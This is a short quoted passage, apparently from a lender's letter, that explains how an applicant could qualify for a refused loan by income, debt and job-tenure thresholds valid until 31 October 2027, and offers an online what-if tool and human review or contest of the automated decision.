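> If you would like to apply again, we recommend two ways to qualify. Until 31 October 2027, we will approve the same loan if our records show no more than one missed payment and you have either:
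>
> - an income between £50,000 and £60,000, no more than £10,000 of debt, and at least one year in your job; or
> - an income of at least £35,000, no debt, and at least two years in your job.
>
> We recommend aiming for an income about £2,000 above the minimum, because the payroll data we receive can differ slightly from yours. If you change jobs, your time in the job starts again. After 31 October 2027, our rules may be different.
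>
> You can try other figures on our website, using the system that made this decision. You can also ask a member of staff to review the decision, tell us your point of view, or contest the result.
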